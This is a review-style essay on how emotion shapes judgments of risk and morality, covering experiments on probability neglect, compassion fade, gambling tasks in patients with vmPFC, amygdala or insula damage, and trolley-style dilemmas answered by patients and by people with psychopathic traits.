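Researchers can also run the reverse experiment, changing the probability of a harm and leaving everything else about it alone. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) asked some people how much they would pay to avoid an experiment in which they might get a short, painful but harmless electric shock. They asked others how much they would pay to avoid one in which they might lose $20. Each person considered a single probability. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, reports the median answers:

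| Bad outcome | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The answers about money are fairly sensible. A 1 percent chance of losing $20 has an expected cost of 20 cents, so $1 is a lot to pay to avoid it, but $18 is close to the $19.80 expected cost of a 99 percent chance. The answers about the shock are much stranger. If avoiding an almost certain shock is worth $10, avoiding a 1 percent chance of one should be worth about 10 cents, but people offered $7. Sunstein regards this as the clearest demonstration of probability neglect.

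Roeser's defense of public fears does not help here, because the likely and unlikely shocks do not differ in fairness or consent. A better defense is that people were paying to avoid the worry. Sunstein describes experiments in which people waited through a countdown for a real shock. Their bodies reacted more when they expected a stronger shock, but the probability made no difference. If waiting is equally unpleasant at 1 percent and 99 percent, it is reasonable to pay about the same to escape it, but the worry then contains no information about the probability.

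### Ignoring a probability or distorting it

Rottenstreich and Hsee thought people give small probabilities too much weight, especially when the outcome is emotional. They did not conclude that people ignored the probability. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015) set out to test the two explanations against each other in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*.

Researchers asked 82 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of 12 side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of medications, such as one with a 15 percent chance of fever and another with a 10 percent chance of diarrhea. They also chose between matching gambles, in which the researchers replaced each side effect with the amount that student would have paid to avoid it. The students made the same choice in both versions only 55 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.

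Suter and colleagues compared two models of each student's choices. One was maximin, on which the student picks the medication with the milder side effect, however likely it is. The other was prospect theory, on which the student multiplies the badness of an outcome by a weight, *w*, that is a distorted version of its probability, *p*:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A lower γ makes the weight respond less to changes in probability, and a higher δ raises all the weights. With the average values for the money gambles (γ = 0.49, δ = 1.72), a 1 percent chance gets a weight of 0.15 and a 99 percent chance gets 0.94. With the average values for side effects (γ = 0.34, δ = 5.58), the weights are 0.54 and 0.96. So someone who distorts probabilities without ignoring them can treat a 99 percent chance of a side effect as less than twice as bad as a 1 percent chance. The nearly flat response to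 the shock therefore does not prove that anyone ignored the probability.

For the money gambles, prospect theory was the better model for 95 percent of the students, and maximin for none. For the medications, prospect theory fitted 29 percent, maximin fitted 31 percent, and neither fitted the other 40 percent. Some people, but not most, seem to ignore probabilities when the outcome is unpleasant enough.

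These percentages come from students who saw only the names of the side effects. The other students also saw the sum of money beside each side effect, and the pattern was much the same. This suggests that the pattern didn't arise just because a fever, unlike a sum of money, can't be multiplied by 15 percent.

The difference between neglecting probability and distorting it matters if engineers cut the yearly chance of technology A's accident from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million. A person following maximin would be just as concerned as before. A person following the curve for side effects would respond to this hundredfold improvement as if it were fourfold, because the weight would fall from about 0.20 to 0.05. These weights come from extending the curve beyond the data.

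It is less clear how much of this is due to emotion. The students rated the side effects as only slightly more upsetting than the matching losses, at 6.3 against 5.7 on a ten-point scale, and the German word in the question covers annoyance as well as distress. Among the money gambles alone, students paid less attention to probability when the losses upset them more, but those losses were also much larger. Other researchers have found similar results with other kinds of outcome. *Feeling the numbers* (2014) reports that people respond less to probability when the prize is a $100 voucher for a romantic dinner than when it is a $100 voucher for an electricity bill. In *Money does not stink*, people responded less to probability when they gambled with unpleasant smells than when they gambled with the sums they would have paid to avoid those smells. None of these experiments involved anything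 like dread of a catastrophe.

### Sunstein's case, in the laboratory and in court

Sunstein asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in their drinking water. When he described the cancer plainly, students facing a risk of 1 in 100,000 offered an average of $194, and those facing 1 in a million offered $71. When he added that the cancer was gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $241 and $133. The tenfold difference in risk multiplied the average offer by 2.7 in the plain version and by 1.8 in the gruesome one. Sunstein had predicted a smaller effect in the gruesome version, but the difference between the two versions was not statistically significant.

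Even the students who read the plain version fell far short of a tenfold increase. In another study that Sunstein cites, people would pay the same average insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Most people have little sense of how much these risks differ, whether or not they are frightened, so removing their dread would not be enough to correct their responses.

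Sunstein distinguishes neglecting a probability from misjudging it. After reading about a shark attack, one swimmer may think that attacks are common, while another may know they are rare and stay out of the water anyway. Statistics could help only the first swimmer. Sunstein admits that in real cases it is hard to tell which mistake people are making.

He argues that American courts were already guarding against probability neglect before it had a name. In a 1980 case about benzene, the federal workplace safety agency argued that it only had to show that a substance causes cancer. The Supreme Court required it to show a significant risk, and suggested that 1 in 1,000 might qualify but 1 in a billion would not. In 1991 an appeals court struck down a ban on asbestos products. By the regulator's own figures, banning asbestos shingles would have saved a third of a life, at a cost of $72 million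 to $106 million per life saved.

Sunstein's example of lawmakers giving in to probability neglect is Love Canal, where residents blamed abandoned chemical waste for their illnesses. The health department publicized studies that found little evidence of harm, but these did not calm the residents. The government began cleaning up such sites across the country without examining how likely they were to make anyone ill. Love Canal is weaker evidence of neglect than the shock experiment, because the residents had not agreed to live with the waste and may have had good reason to distrust officials.

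Outrage can greatly distort judgments of danger. In simulations that Sunstein cites, people found nuclear waste much more threatening than radon, a natural radioactive gas, even when the risk was identical. The researchers estimated that outrage had almost as much effect on their judgments as a 4,000-fold increase in the risk.

Sunstein makes a large exception for situations in which nobody can assign a probability. He thinks it is then reasonable to concentrate on the worst case, and suggests the anthrax letters of 2001 may have been such a situation. The same may be true of many new technologies, so his criticism applies best to dangers that scientists can already measure.

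### Treating an unlikely loss as nothing

People also underreact to small probabilities. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid for insurance against losing $4, with real money at stake. They varied the chance of loss from 1 to 90 percent, and average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1 percent. There the expected loss was 4 cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid far more than 4 cents. The same split appeared when the researchers raised the loss to $40, and it lasted through 50 rounds. (Experience may not have taught people much, since anyone facing a 1 percent chance each time has about a 60 percent chance of getting through 50 rounds without a loss.)

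An average can hide such a split. If three people in four bid nothing against the $40 loss and the fourth bids $1.60, the average bid is 40 cents, which equals the expected loss even though three of the bids are too low and the other is too high.

Worry seems to separate people who pay nothing for insurance against unlikely losses from those who pay far too much. Schade, Kunreuther and Kaas (2002), in *Low-probability insurance decisions*, found that people's choice depended on how concerned they were and was unrelated to how likely they thought the loss was. Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger (2012), in *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters*, again found that many people would pay nothing and many others surprisingly large amounts, this time with large sums at stake. When the probabilities were vague, worry mattered much more than people's own estimates of them, and raising the chance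 of loss a thousandfold had almost no effect on what they would pay.

People need insurance more against losing a house than against losing $40. Yet *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against a risk when its probability is below some threshold. Sunstein mentions a study in which 90 percent of people said they would not wear a seat belt after learning that the chance of dying on a single car trip was 1 in 4 million. Over 40,000 trips, the chance of dying would be about 1 percent.

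Vivid fears can correct this kind of neglect. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein writes that people are far more likely to protect themselves if someone reminds them of cases in which things went wrong. A homeowner who remembers her neighbor's flooded kitchen buys insurance. That may well be the right decision, but she might also have bought it at ten times the fair price.

People also value eliminating a risk much more than reducing it. According to Sunstein, they are far more enthusiastic about cutting a risk from 1 percent to zero than from 4 percent to 3 percent. This may be part of the appeal of technology B, which removes the possibility of a catastrophic accident.

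### One child, two children, eight children

In *Music, pandas, and muggers*, Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004) distinguish between valuing things by calculation, where the value rises steadily with their number, and valuing them by feeling, where it depends much less on number. In one of their experiments, people who saw photographs of pandas gave about as much to help one panda as to help four.

With human victims, the response may even fall as the number rises. Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues (2014), in *Compassion Fade*, showed Swedish students photographs of named children in need and asked how much they would give. These are the average gifts in kronor:

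| Type of gift | One child | Two children | Eight children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, 208 students | 37.7 | 26.3 | not asked |
| Real, 168 students | 24.5 | 21.5 | not asked |
| Real, 107 students who saw every group size | 24.9 | 23.4 | 21.3 |
| Imagined, unrelated children | 31.8 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
| Imagined, children from one family | not applicable | 32.9 | 32.1 |

The fall was smaller when students gave real money. In the study of 168 students, it was statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a fall but not a rise. In the last study, of 131 participants, the fall disappeared when the researchers photographed the children together and called them a family. *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* (Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues, 2013) also found that compassion for nonhuman victims faded only among people who were not environmentalists.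 So the fading is not a fixed limit on what people can feel.

*Helping one or helping many?* combined 41 studies, with 13,259 participants, and found that people intended to help less and gave less help when the group of victims was larger.

Gifts are an imperfect measure of how bad people think a harm is. Twenty-five kronor buys the same amount of food whether one child eats it or eight share it, so a donor who gives the same amount in both cases may still think that eight hungry children are worse than one. Västfjäll and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, by Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov, that avoids this problem. Treating a group of eight sick children cost the same in total as treating one, so the same money would have saved eight times as many lives, but people gave far more for the single child.

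It is also unclear whether these results apply to dread. Västfjäll measured activity in the muscles people use to smile and frown. The smiling response was weaker for two or eight children than for one, which accounted for the smaller gifts, but the frowning response did not fall. People seem to have felt less pleasure in helping, but no less distress. Similarly, Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga found in *Whoever Saves One Life Saves the World* that learning of other children they cannot reach reduces the warm glow people get from giving and makes them less willing to help.

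In Västfjäll's last study, 559 American students chose between two responses to a chemical leak. Plan A had an even chance of 40 or 60 deaths, for an expected toll of 50. Plan B had an even chance of 150 deaths or none, for an expected toll of 75. About half chose B, many of them because it might save everyone. When B's better outcome included the death of one engineer, shown with his name and photograph, only 34 percent chose it. The added death hardly changed B's expected toll, but it led more students to choose A, the plan with fewer expected deaths. With three named engineers, 40 percent chose B, though the rise from 34 percent could have been chance.

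### Where feelings follow the numbers

People's feelings do vary with the severity of a harm to one person. In the Basel study, the side effects that students found more upsetting were generally those they would pay more to avoid, with an average correlation of 0.88. But neither this study nor the experiments with children and chemical leaks can show whether people dread a million deaths more than a thousand.

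Feelings about probability depend heavily on what people picture. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which clinicians decided whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. 41 percent refused when they read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit an act of violence, but only 21 percent refused when they read that such patients had a 20 percent chance of doing so. The first wording made people imagine someone attacking a victim.

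People's choices sometimes respond to probability more than their feelings do. In a study of risky investments that Sunstein cites, the prices people offered changed with the stated probabilities, but their worry hardly did. Slovic and colleagues report that toxicologists took the dose into account when judging a cancer-causing chemical, while the public tended to think any exposure was quite risky.

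A judge who felt no dread and multiplied probabilities by death tolls would therefore do better than most people on the first two measures, if the numbers were accurate. But the people who bid nothing for insurance weren't worried either, and they did no better than those who bid too much. Taking away dread may only change which mistake people make if they have never learned to multiply probabilities by losses.

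## Risky choices of people with damaged emotional systems

Some people have lost part of their capacity for emotion to a stroke, a tumor or a brain infection, and researchers have studied how they gamble. The most famous is a man called E.V.R. *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017) describes him as prudent and responsible until he was 35. Then an operation for a brain tumor damaged his ventromedial prefrontal cortex, or vmPFC, which lies low in the middle of the frontal lobes. He became too unreliable to keep his job and went bankrupt in an ill-advised business. His marriage ended, and he had to move in with his parents. But he still did well on tests of intelligence, language and attention.

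### How the body might mark an option as bad

Antonio Damasio, who studied E.V.R., thought the man's trouble was that he no longer felt anything about his options. In *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996), he proposed that somatic (bodily) signals normally mark an option as good or bad before we have finished reasoning about it. In his account, the vmPFC stores links between kinds of situation and the emotions that went with them in the past. When a similar situation comes up, the vmPFC prompts the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, to set off bodily changes such as sweating. The insula (a fold of the cortex) and some neighboring areas register these changes. Sometimes the brain produces the same pattern of activity in those areas without involving the body.

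Suppose a manager once hired a charming liar. When she interviews another charming candidate, she feels uneasy before she can say why, and checks his references more carefully. E.V.R. might remember the liar just as clearly but feel no unease. According to Damasio, a person without such feelings finds all the options about equally attractive and has to compare them one by one, which is slow and leads to mistakes.

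People with vmPFC damage still have emotions. Their skin responds normally to loud noises but not to disturbing pictures. Schneider and Koenigs report that these patients are often more irritable than other people, and that studies disagree about whether they feel less regret. These patients seem most clearly to lack emotion about things they are only thinking of. That makes them relevant here, because dread is a response to something that has not happened.

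### The card game

In *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex*, Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (1994) introduced what is now called the Iowa Gambling Task to reproduce E.V.R.'s trouble in the laboratory. A player gets $2,000 in play money and draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card from decks A and B pays $100, and every card from C and D pays $50. Some cards also carry a penalty, and nobody tells the player how large the penalties are or when they will come.

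Ten cards from A or B bring in $1,000 but cost $1,250 in penalties, an average loss of $25 a card. B's penalties are rarer and larger than A's but add up to the same total. Ten cards from C or D bring in $500 and cost $250, an average gain of $25 a card. Someone who drew only from A and B would lose $2,500 over the whole game, more than the original loan.

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favored A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. So did nine people with damage to other parts of the brain. E.V.R. and six similar patients kept going back to A and B. These patients had not improved when Bechara and colleagues retested them up to several months later, although healthy players had.

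*Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) adds sweat measurements from seven patients and 12 healthy people. Damasio reports that the healthy players began to sweat in the seconds before they drew from a bad deck. The patients did not, though they sweated normally after losing money. This fits his hypothesis, but the healthy players might first have worked out which decks were bad and then become nervous. Damasio answers that the sweating began before they could say anything about which decks were good or bad. That reply is reasonable if players can report everything they have noticed, but it is hard to be sure that they can.

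The patients did react to losses. After a large penalty they avoided the deck for a few cards, as healthy players did, but then they returned to it. Bechara and colleagues also tried a reversed game, in which the penalties came immediately and the rewards came later. In that game, the immediate penalties led the patients to avoid decks that would have produced a gain in the end. So the patients seem to respond to immediate outcomes and neglect later ones, whether good or bad.

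### The coin game

Damasio described a patient with vmPFC damage who drove across a patch of ice that had sent other drivers into a skid. The others had panicked and braked, but he remembered not to brake and drove on safely. In *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) looked for a gamble in which fear would likewise lead people to do the wrong thing.

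Each player started with $20 and played 20 rounds. In each round, the player could keep $1 or stake it on a coin toss, losing the dollar on heads and receiving $2.50 on tails. Staking the dollar was worth (0.5 × $0) + (0.5 × $2.50) = $1.25 on average, compared with $1 for keeping it. A player who staked the dollar every round would finish with $25 on average and had a 13 percent chance of finishing with less than the original $20.

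The 15 patients had damage to the vmPFC region, the amygdala, or the insula and neighboring areas. Shiv and colleagues compared them with 19 healthy people and seven people with brain damage elsewhere. The bottom row of the table shows what each group would have earned on average if exactly half of its tosses had come up tails.

| | Patients | Healthy people | Damage elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
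| Rounds invested | 83.7% | 57.6% | 60.7% |
| Invested after a win | 84.0% | 61.7% | 75.0% |
| Invested after a loss | 85.2% | 40.5% | 37.1% |
| Average earnings | $25.70 | $22.80 | $20.07 |
| Earnings with average luck | $24.20 | $22.90 | $23.00 |

All three groups invested readily at first. The healthy players then grew more cautious, especially after losses. Losing seems to have upset them, since if they had simply miscalculated the value of a toss, they should have been reluctant to invest from the beginning.

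The patients' advantage is smaller than the earnings suggest. Their $25.70 is more than even perfect play would bring on average, so they were also lucky. With average luck they would have finished about $1.30 ahead of the healthy players instead of $2.90. A companion paper, *The dark side of emotion in decision-making* (Shiv, Loewenstein and Bechara, 2005), reports average earnings of $24.60 for 12 patients, and their lead over healthy players was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The difference in how often people invested is much firmer evidence than the difference in what they earned.

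### Why boldness paid in one game and not the other

The patients may have behaved similarly in both games, letting past losses affect their later choices too little. In the coin game, each bold choice gained 25 cents on average and could never lose more than a dollar. In the card game, each bold choice lost $25 on average, and a single penalty could cancel the winnings from many cards.

The games also differ in whether a loss is evidence about later results. A penalty from deck B helps a player judge that deck, but coin tosses are independent, so losing one is no reason to become more cautious. Healthy people grew cautious after losses in both games, which helped them only in the card game.

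Real technologies can resemble either game. If a well-understood type of machine fails about as often as engineers predicted, the latest failure is a poor reason to abandon it. But a near miss at a new kind of reactor may show that the engineers were wrong about the odds, and an inspector who ignores it makes the same mistake the patients made with the cards.

Shiv is careful not to recommend a life without emotion. In Stanford GSB's *Baba Shiv* (2005), he points out that people with damaged emotional systems typically lose their jobs and friends and often go bankrupt.

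### When the odds are in plain view

The card game has critics. Schneider and Koenigs cite studies in which damage to other frontal areas also led to poor play, perhaps by weakening general abilities such as planning. The bad decks also look best at first, so players have to give up an early preference. People with vmPFC damage are slow to do that even in tasks that have little to do with danger. A study of 344 people with brain damage did link poor play most strongly to the vmPFC, but that finding doesn't show whether the patients lacked a warning feeling or only had trouble changing their minds.

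*Differential effects of insular and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions on risky decision-making* (Clark, Bechara and colleagues, 2008) avoided this problem by showing people the odds, so they didn't have to learn anything from one round to the next. Players saw ten boxes, some red and some blue, and guessed the color of the one that hid a token. They then bet between 5 and 95 percent of their points on the guess.

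All the groups usually picked the more common color, so they understood the probabilities. The 20 people with vmPFC damage bet more than healthy people at all odds, but they lowered their bets as the odds got worse, as healthy people did. The 13 people with insula damage also bet more, but they hardly lowered their bets when the ratio of boxes went from 9:1 to 6:4. They went bankrupt more often and finished with the fewest points. Whether people use the odds when deciding how much to risk therefore depends greatly on which part of the emotional system is damaged.

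Whether the patients bet too much depends on what they wanted. Bets paid even money, so with six of the ten boxes in a player's favor, staking 50 points gains (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 50) = 10 points on average, and staking more gains more. A player who cared only about the average would bet the maximum at any favorable odds. Clark and colleagues simulated the game on a computer with random outcomes, and the bets typical of both groups of patients earned somewhat more on average than healthy people's bets, but the results were nearly twice as spread out. Healthy people gave up some expected points for a smaller chance of ruin, much as someone who prefers technology B gives up expected lives to avoid a catastrophe.

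### Gains, losses and the amygdala

Weller and colleagues (2007), in *Neural Correlates of Adaptive Decision Making for Risky Gains and Losses*, asked whether emotion matters equally in choices about gains and losses. *A neuropsychological approach to understanding risk-taking for potential gains and losses* (Levin, Xue and colleagues, 2012) explains the method. In some trials, a player chooses between a sure gain of one coin and a one-in-three chance of winning five, so the gamble is better on average. In others, the player chooses between a sure loss of one coin and a one-in-three chance of losing five, so the gamble is worse on average.

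People with vmPFC damage took too many risks both when they could win and when they could lose, and they responded less than healthy people to differences in expected value. People with amygdala damage chose badly when they could win but about as well as healthy people when they could lose. Levin and colleagues suggest that the brain has more than one system for avoiding losses, so the insula can compensate for a damaged amygdala.

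This is compatible with a 2010 study by Benedetto De Martino and colleagues, in which two people with amygdala damage showed no loss aversion. Caltech gives the example of an even chance of winning $20 or losing $15. Most people refuse this gamble, although it is worth $2.50 on average. The two patients accepted such gambles far more often than other people. A person who gives losses the same weight as gains will accept this gamble and still refuse to risk five coins to save one, because both choices are better on average.

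The way a choice is described can still influence people with amygdala damage. In *Framing effect following bilateral amygdala lesion*, two patients gambled more than healthy people did, but they also gambled more when the researchers described a choice in terms of losses rather than gains.

Another experiment tested something closer to ordinary fear. In *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior in a Human Benzodiazepine-Sensitive Approach–Avoidance Conflict Test*, two patients with amygdala damage collected tokens in a computer game while a predator slept nearby. They spent less time in the safe corner than healthy players did, though they did not underestimate how likely the predator was to wake. Over the whole game, they kept about as many tokens as the healthy players.

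Less emotion sometimes goes with more caution. Levin and colleagues mention a later study in which people with insula damage took fewer risks than healthy people, the opposite of what Shiv and Clark found. *Decision making in frontotemporal dementia* (Tavakolan Haghighi, Bertasini and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on a disease that often dulls emotion and makes people impulsive. In one test, players earn money for each pump of air into a balloon but lose it if the balloon bursts. People with the disease stopped pumping earlier than healthy people.

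### Wavering preferences

A judge could also go wrong by being inconsistent. Suppose someone prefers a coal plant to a reactor, a reactor to a dam, and a dam to a coal plant. These preferences are intransitive, so whichever option the person chooses, they would prefer another. In earlier studies, people with vmPFC damage made more circular choices of this kind than healthy people, which suggested that they had no real ranking of the options.

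Yu, Dana and Kable (2022), in *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences*, noticed that a person who merely wavers will also go round in circles now and then. To tell the two apart, they had 13 people with vmPFC damage choose between pairs of artworks, chocolate bars and gambles, and repeated each of the main pairs 15 times. If a person always chooses from some consistent ranking, but the ranking can change from one moment to the next, then for any options X, Y and Z:

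P(X over Y) + P(Y over Z) − P(X over Z) ≤ 1

For example, someone who picks X over Y 90 percent of the time, and Y over Z 90 percent of the time, must pick X over Z at least 80 percent of the time.

None of the people with vmPFC damage broke this rule more than chance would explain in any of the three categories, while four of the 20 healthy people did when choosing between gambles. But the patients changed their minds more often. In a separate set of pairs that they saw only once, 9.9 percent of their choices were circular, compared with 5.7 percent for healthy people.

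So the patients could still value and rank things. If an intact vmPFC mainly keeps a ranking steady, a person with a damaged one might choose technology A on Monday and B on Friday without learning anything new. A written rule might also keep the ranking steady, but this study didn't test that.

### A card that nobody draws

Most of these studies tested fewer than 20 patients, and some tested only two. A stroke or tumor rarely damages only one region, and people with vmPFC damage can also have trouble with memory and with imagining the future. They may overlook a distant danger because they never pictured it. A judge who feels no dread but can picture the danger clearly would not necessarily make the same mistake.

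The stakes were also small. The most a player could lose in the coin game was $20, and someone who invested every time would lose it all about once in a million games. No lives depended on the choices, so the studies cannot show how the patients would weigh a thousand deaths against a million.

None of the tasks included a very rare catastrophe, and the card game could not easily have included one. If a fifth deck paid well but one card in 10,000 ruined the player, someone who drew 100 cards would have a 99 percent chance of never seeing that card. Healthy players would learn to like the deck, and their bodies would not warn them, because the signals Damasio describes depend on past experience. They would do no better than E.V.R. unless somebody told them about the card. They might then feel uneasy at the thought of it when he might not, but researchers have not tested this.

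## Moral judgments of people with reduced emotion

In the gambling experiments, players risked only their own winnings. Other researchers asked people with damaged emotional systems whether they would kill one person to save several. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 short scenarios to six people with vmPFC damage. According to relatives and clinical interviews, the patients had lost much of their empathy, embarrassment and guilt. Like Damasio's other patients, they were still generally intelligent and presumably knew ordinary moral rules.

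Eighteen of the scenarios raised no moral question. Another 11 mostly involved less emotional, indirect harms, such as diverting a runaway boxcar away from five people and toward one. The patients answered these 29 scenarios much as healthy people and people with other brain damage did. The remaining 21 involved more direct harm, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar from hitting five people.

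Even then, the patients all refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it, and they rejected seven other actions that almost nobody else accepted. But in each of the 13 scenarios that divided other people, such as smothering one's own baby to save a number of people, a larger share of the patients than of others approved of the harm. Overall, the patients' odds of approving were about five times as high. Thomas, Croft and Tranel later found the same tendency when the harm was indirect but fell on a relative, and the people saved were strangers.

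Koenigs and colleagues think the patients relied on two rules they still knew, that one should not harm people and that one should help as many as possible. Abandoning the baby breaks the first rule and helps nobody else, so the answer is easy. The rules conflict over smothering the baby. Most people also feel horror at the idea, which counts heavily against it, but the patients may have felt little of it.

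### Did the patients care more about the greater good?

The word "utilitarian" in Koenigs's title suggests that the patients wanted to do the most good. Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios could not test this. Five moral philosophers classified the scenarios for them and judged that only eight of the 13 divisive ones clearly set the greater good against a moral duty. Koenigs and colleagues reanalyzed their data using this classification. The patients chose the greater good 71 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for healthy people and 49 percent for people with other brain damage. When the choice was between duty and self-interest, the patients approved of the selfish act only 6 percent of the time, about as rarely as the other two groups.

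The reanalysis resolves the objection about the scenarios, but it doesn't explain the patients' answers. The psychologist Joshua Greene, whose scenarios Koenigs adapted, explains such answers with a dual-process theory. An automatic emotional reaction opposes direct harm, while slower reasoning weighs harms and benefits. If brain damage weakens the emotional reaction, reasoning determines the answer more often. On this reading, the patients resemble the calm calculator who might judge technologies better than frightened people do.

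Their behavior in the Ultimatum Game makes this harder to believe. One player proposes how to split some money, and the other accepts the split or rejects it, in which case neither gets anything. A player who cared only about the money would accept any offer above zero. But people with vmPFC damage rejected unfair offers more often than other people did.

Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, argued that the damage weakens guilt and compassion but leaves anger and indignation. The patients would then approve of pushing the man because they feel little for him, without reasoning any better than other people. Koenigs and colleagues likewise think their patients usually have blunted emotions but lose their temper when provoked. *The role of social cognition in decision making* adds that players in the game gain or lose real money, while the dilemmas have no consequences.

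Other evidence supports the idea that emotion affects people's answers to moral dilemmas. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a dilemma are less likely to approve of the harm, and people with vmPFC damage approve without showing this response. By contrast, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* that people with damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, showed more emotional arousal than other people and approved of sacrificing someone less often.

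Greene could accept that the patients had lost compassion but kept their anger. If compassion normally stops people from pushing the man, losing it would still leave the decision to reasoning. But researchers cannot use Koenigs's scenarios to distinguish a weaker objection to killing one person from a stronger concern for the other five.

### Attempts that fail

Another experiment gives a clearer reason to doubt that the patients are good calculators. In *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) asked nine people with vmPFC damage, five of whom had taken part in Koenigs's study, to judge other people's actions. In some stories, someone tries to poison a friend but mistakes sugar for poison, so the friend is fine. In others, someone puts what she believes is sugar in a friend's coffee, but it is poison.

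All nine patients judged the failed attempts more permissible than the accidents, while healthy people tended to judge the opposite. The patients had understood the stories, since they judged a failed attempt worse than a harmless act done with no bad intention. They also condemned successful attempts as other people did. They seem to have given too little weight to a bad intention when no harm resulted.

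Someone calculating expected value would not make this mistake. Given what the would-be poisoner believed, her action was very likely to kill, even though it happened not to. An inspector of technology A needs to understand this, because an operator who ignores a safety rule will nearly always do so without causing harm. If people with vmPFC damage judge recklessness as they judge failed attempts, they would be too lenient with that operator. However, the people in Young's stories either expected to cause harm or expected not to, and the patients may judge a known risk differently.

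### Psychopathy and concern for consequences

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves callousness, manipulation, a lack of remorse, and impulsive or antisocial behavior. Many people have these traits to a lesser degree, so researchers often study these traits by giving questionnaires to students and other members of the public. People with high scores are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several in trolley dilemmas, though probably not because they care more about the people who would be saved.

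Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, review research that uses the CNI model to separate three influences on such answers: consequences (C), moral norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I). Researchers give people several versions of each dilemma. In one set, the director of a hospital has to decide what to do about a student with a contagious virus. This is what each influence, acting alone, would lead the director to do:

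| Proposed action | Consequences | Norms | Preference for inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give her a drug that stops a deadly virus from spreading but will kill her | Act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps | Don't act | Don't act | Don't act |
| Save her life by moving her out of quarantine, which may spread stomach cramps | Act | Act | Don't act |
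| Save her life by moving her out of quarantine, which may spread a deadly virus | Don't act | Act | Don't act |

A trolley dilemma is like the top row. Someone who acts there may care about the people saved, care little about killing, or simply prefer doing something to doing nothing. Answers to all four versions help to separate these explanations. In the model, consequences decide the answer with probability C. If they don't, norms decide it with probability N, and if norms don't either, the person chooses inaction with probability I. So the probability of acting in the top row is:

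C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I)

Suppose Anna has C = 0.3, N = 0.5 and I = 0.6. She gives the deadly drug with probability 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.44. Ben cares less than Anna about both consequences and norms, with C = 0.2, N = 0.1 and I = 0.5, so his probability is 0.2 + (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.56. In a trolley dilemma, Ben would seem to care more than Anna about the greater good, although he cares less.

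People with high psychopathy scores seem to resemble Ben. In the earliest studies, they were less sensitive to consequences and to norms, and had a weaker preference for inaction. Several later studies found the same, but others, in China, Poland, Britain and the United States, failed to replicate the result for consequences. When Gawronski and Ng combined the studies, psychopathy correlated at −0.45 with sensitivity to norms, −0.16 with preference for inaction and −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences. The last correlation is too small to conclude that such people are generally indifferent to how many others suffer. There is much better evidence that they don't care more about the greater good than other people do, and that they object less to harming someone.

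The same might be true of Koenigs's patients, but Gawronski and Ng reviewed no studies of people with brain damage. The model also describes only patterns in people's answers, not the thoughts or feelings behind them.

### Knowing that something is wrong

A person might judge an action correctly and still be too willing to do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) gave 102 French students a set of dilemmas and asked whether each proposed action was acceptable and whether they would do it. In one, deadly fumes are approaching 53 hospital patients, and the only way to save them is to send the fumes into a room where one patient is sleeping. Students with more psychopathic traits were no more likely to say that this kind of sacrifice was acceptable, but they were more likely to say they would make it.

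If that is right, a test of only what people find acceptable could miss a difference in how they would act. But the effect was barely statistically significant, 91 of the students were women, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do. Studies using the CNI model have also linked psychopathy to both judgments and choices, so the two may be less distinct than Tassy's title suggests.

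Psychopathic traits may also affect which harms a person treats as morally important. Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, wrote scenarios in which, for example, someone throws a rock at a stranger. The rock either knocks the stranger out or just misses him, and he either sees it coming or doesn't. Like other people, those with high psychopathy scores judged it wrong to injure him. But when the rock missed, they did not think the act was significantly worse if it frightened him than if he never noticed. They could tell that he was frightened but apparently did not think it mattered much.

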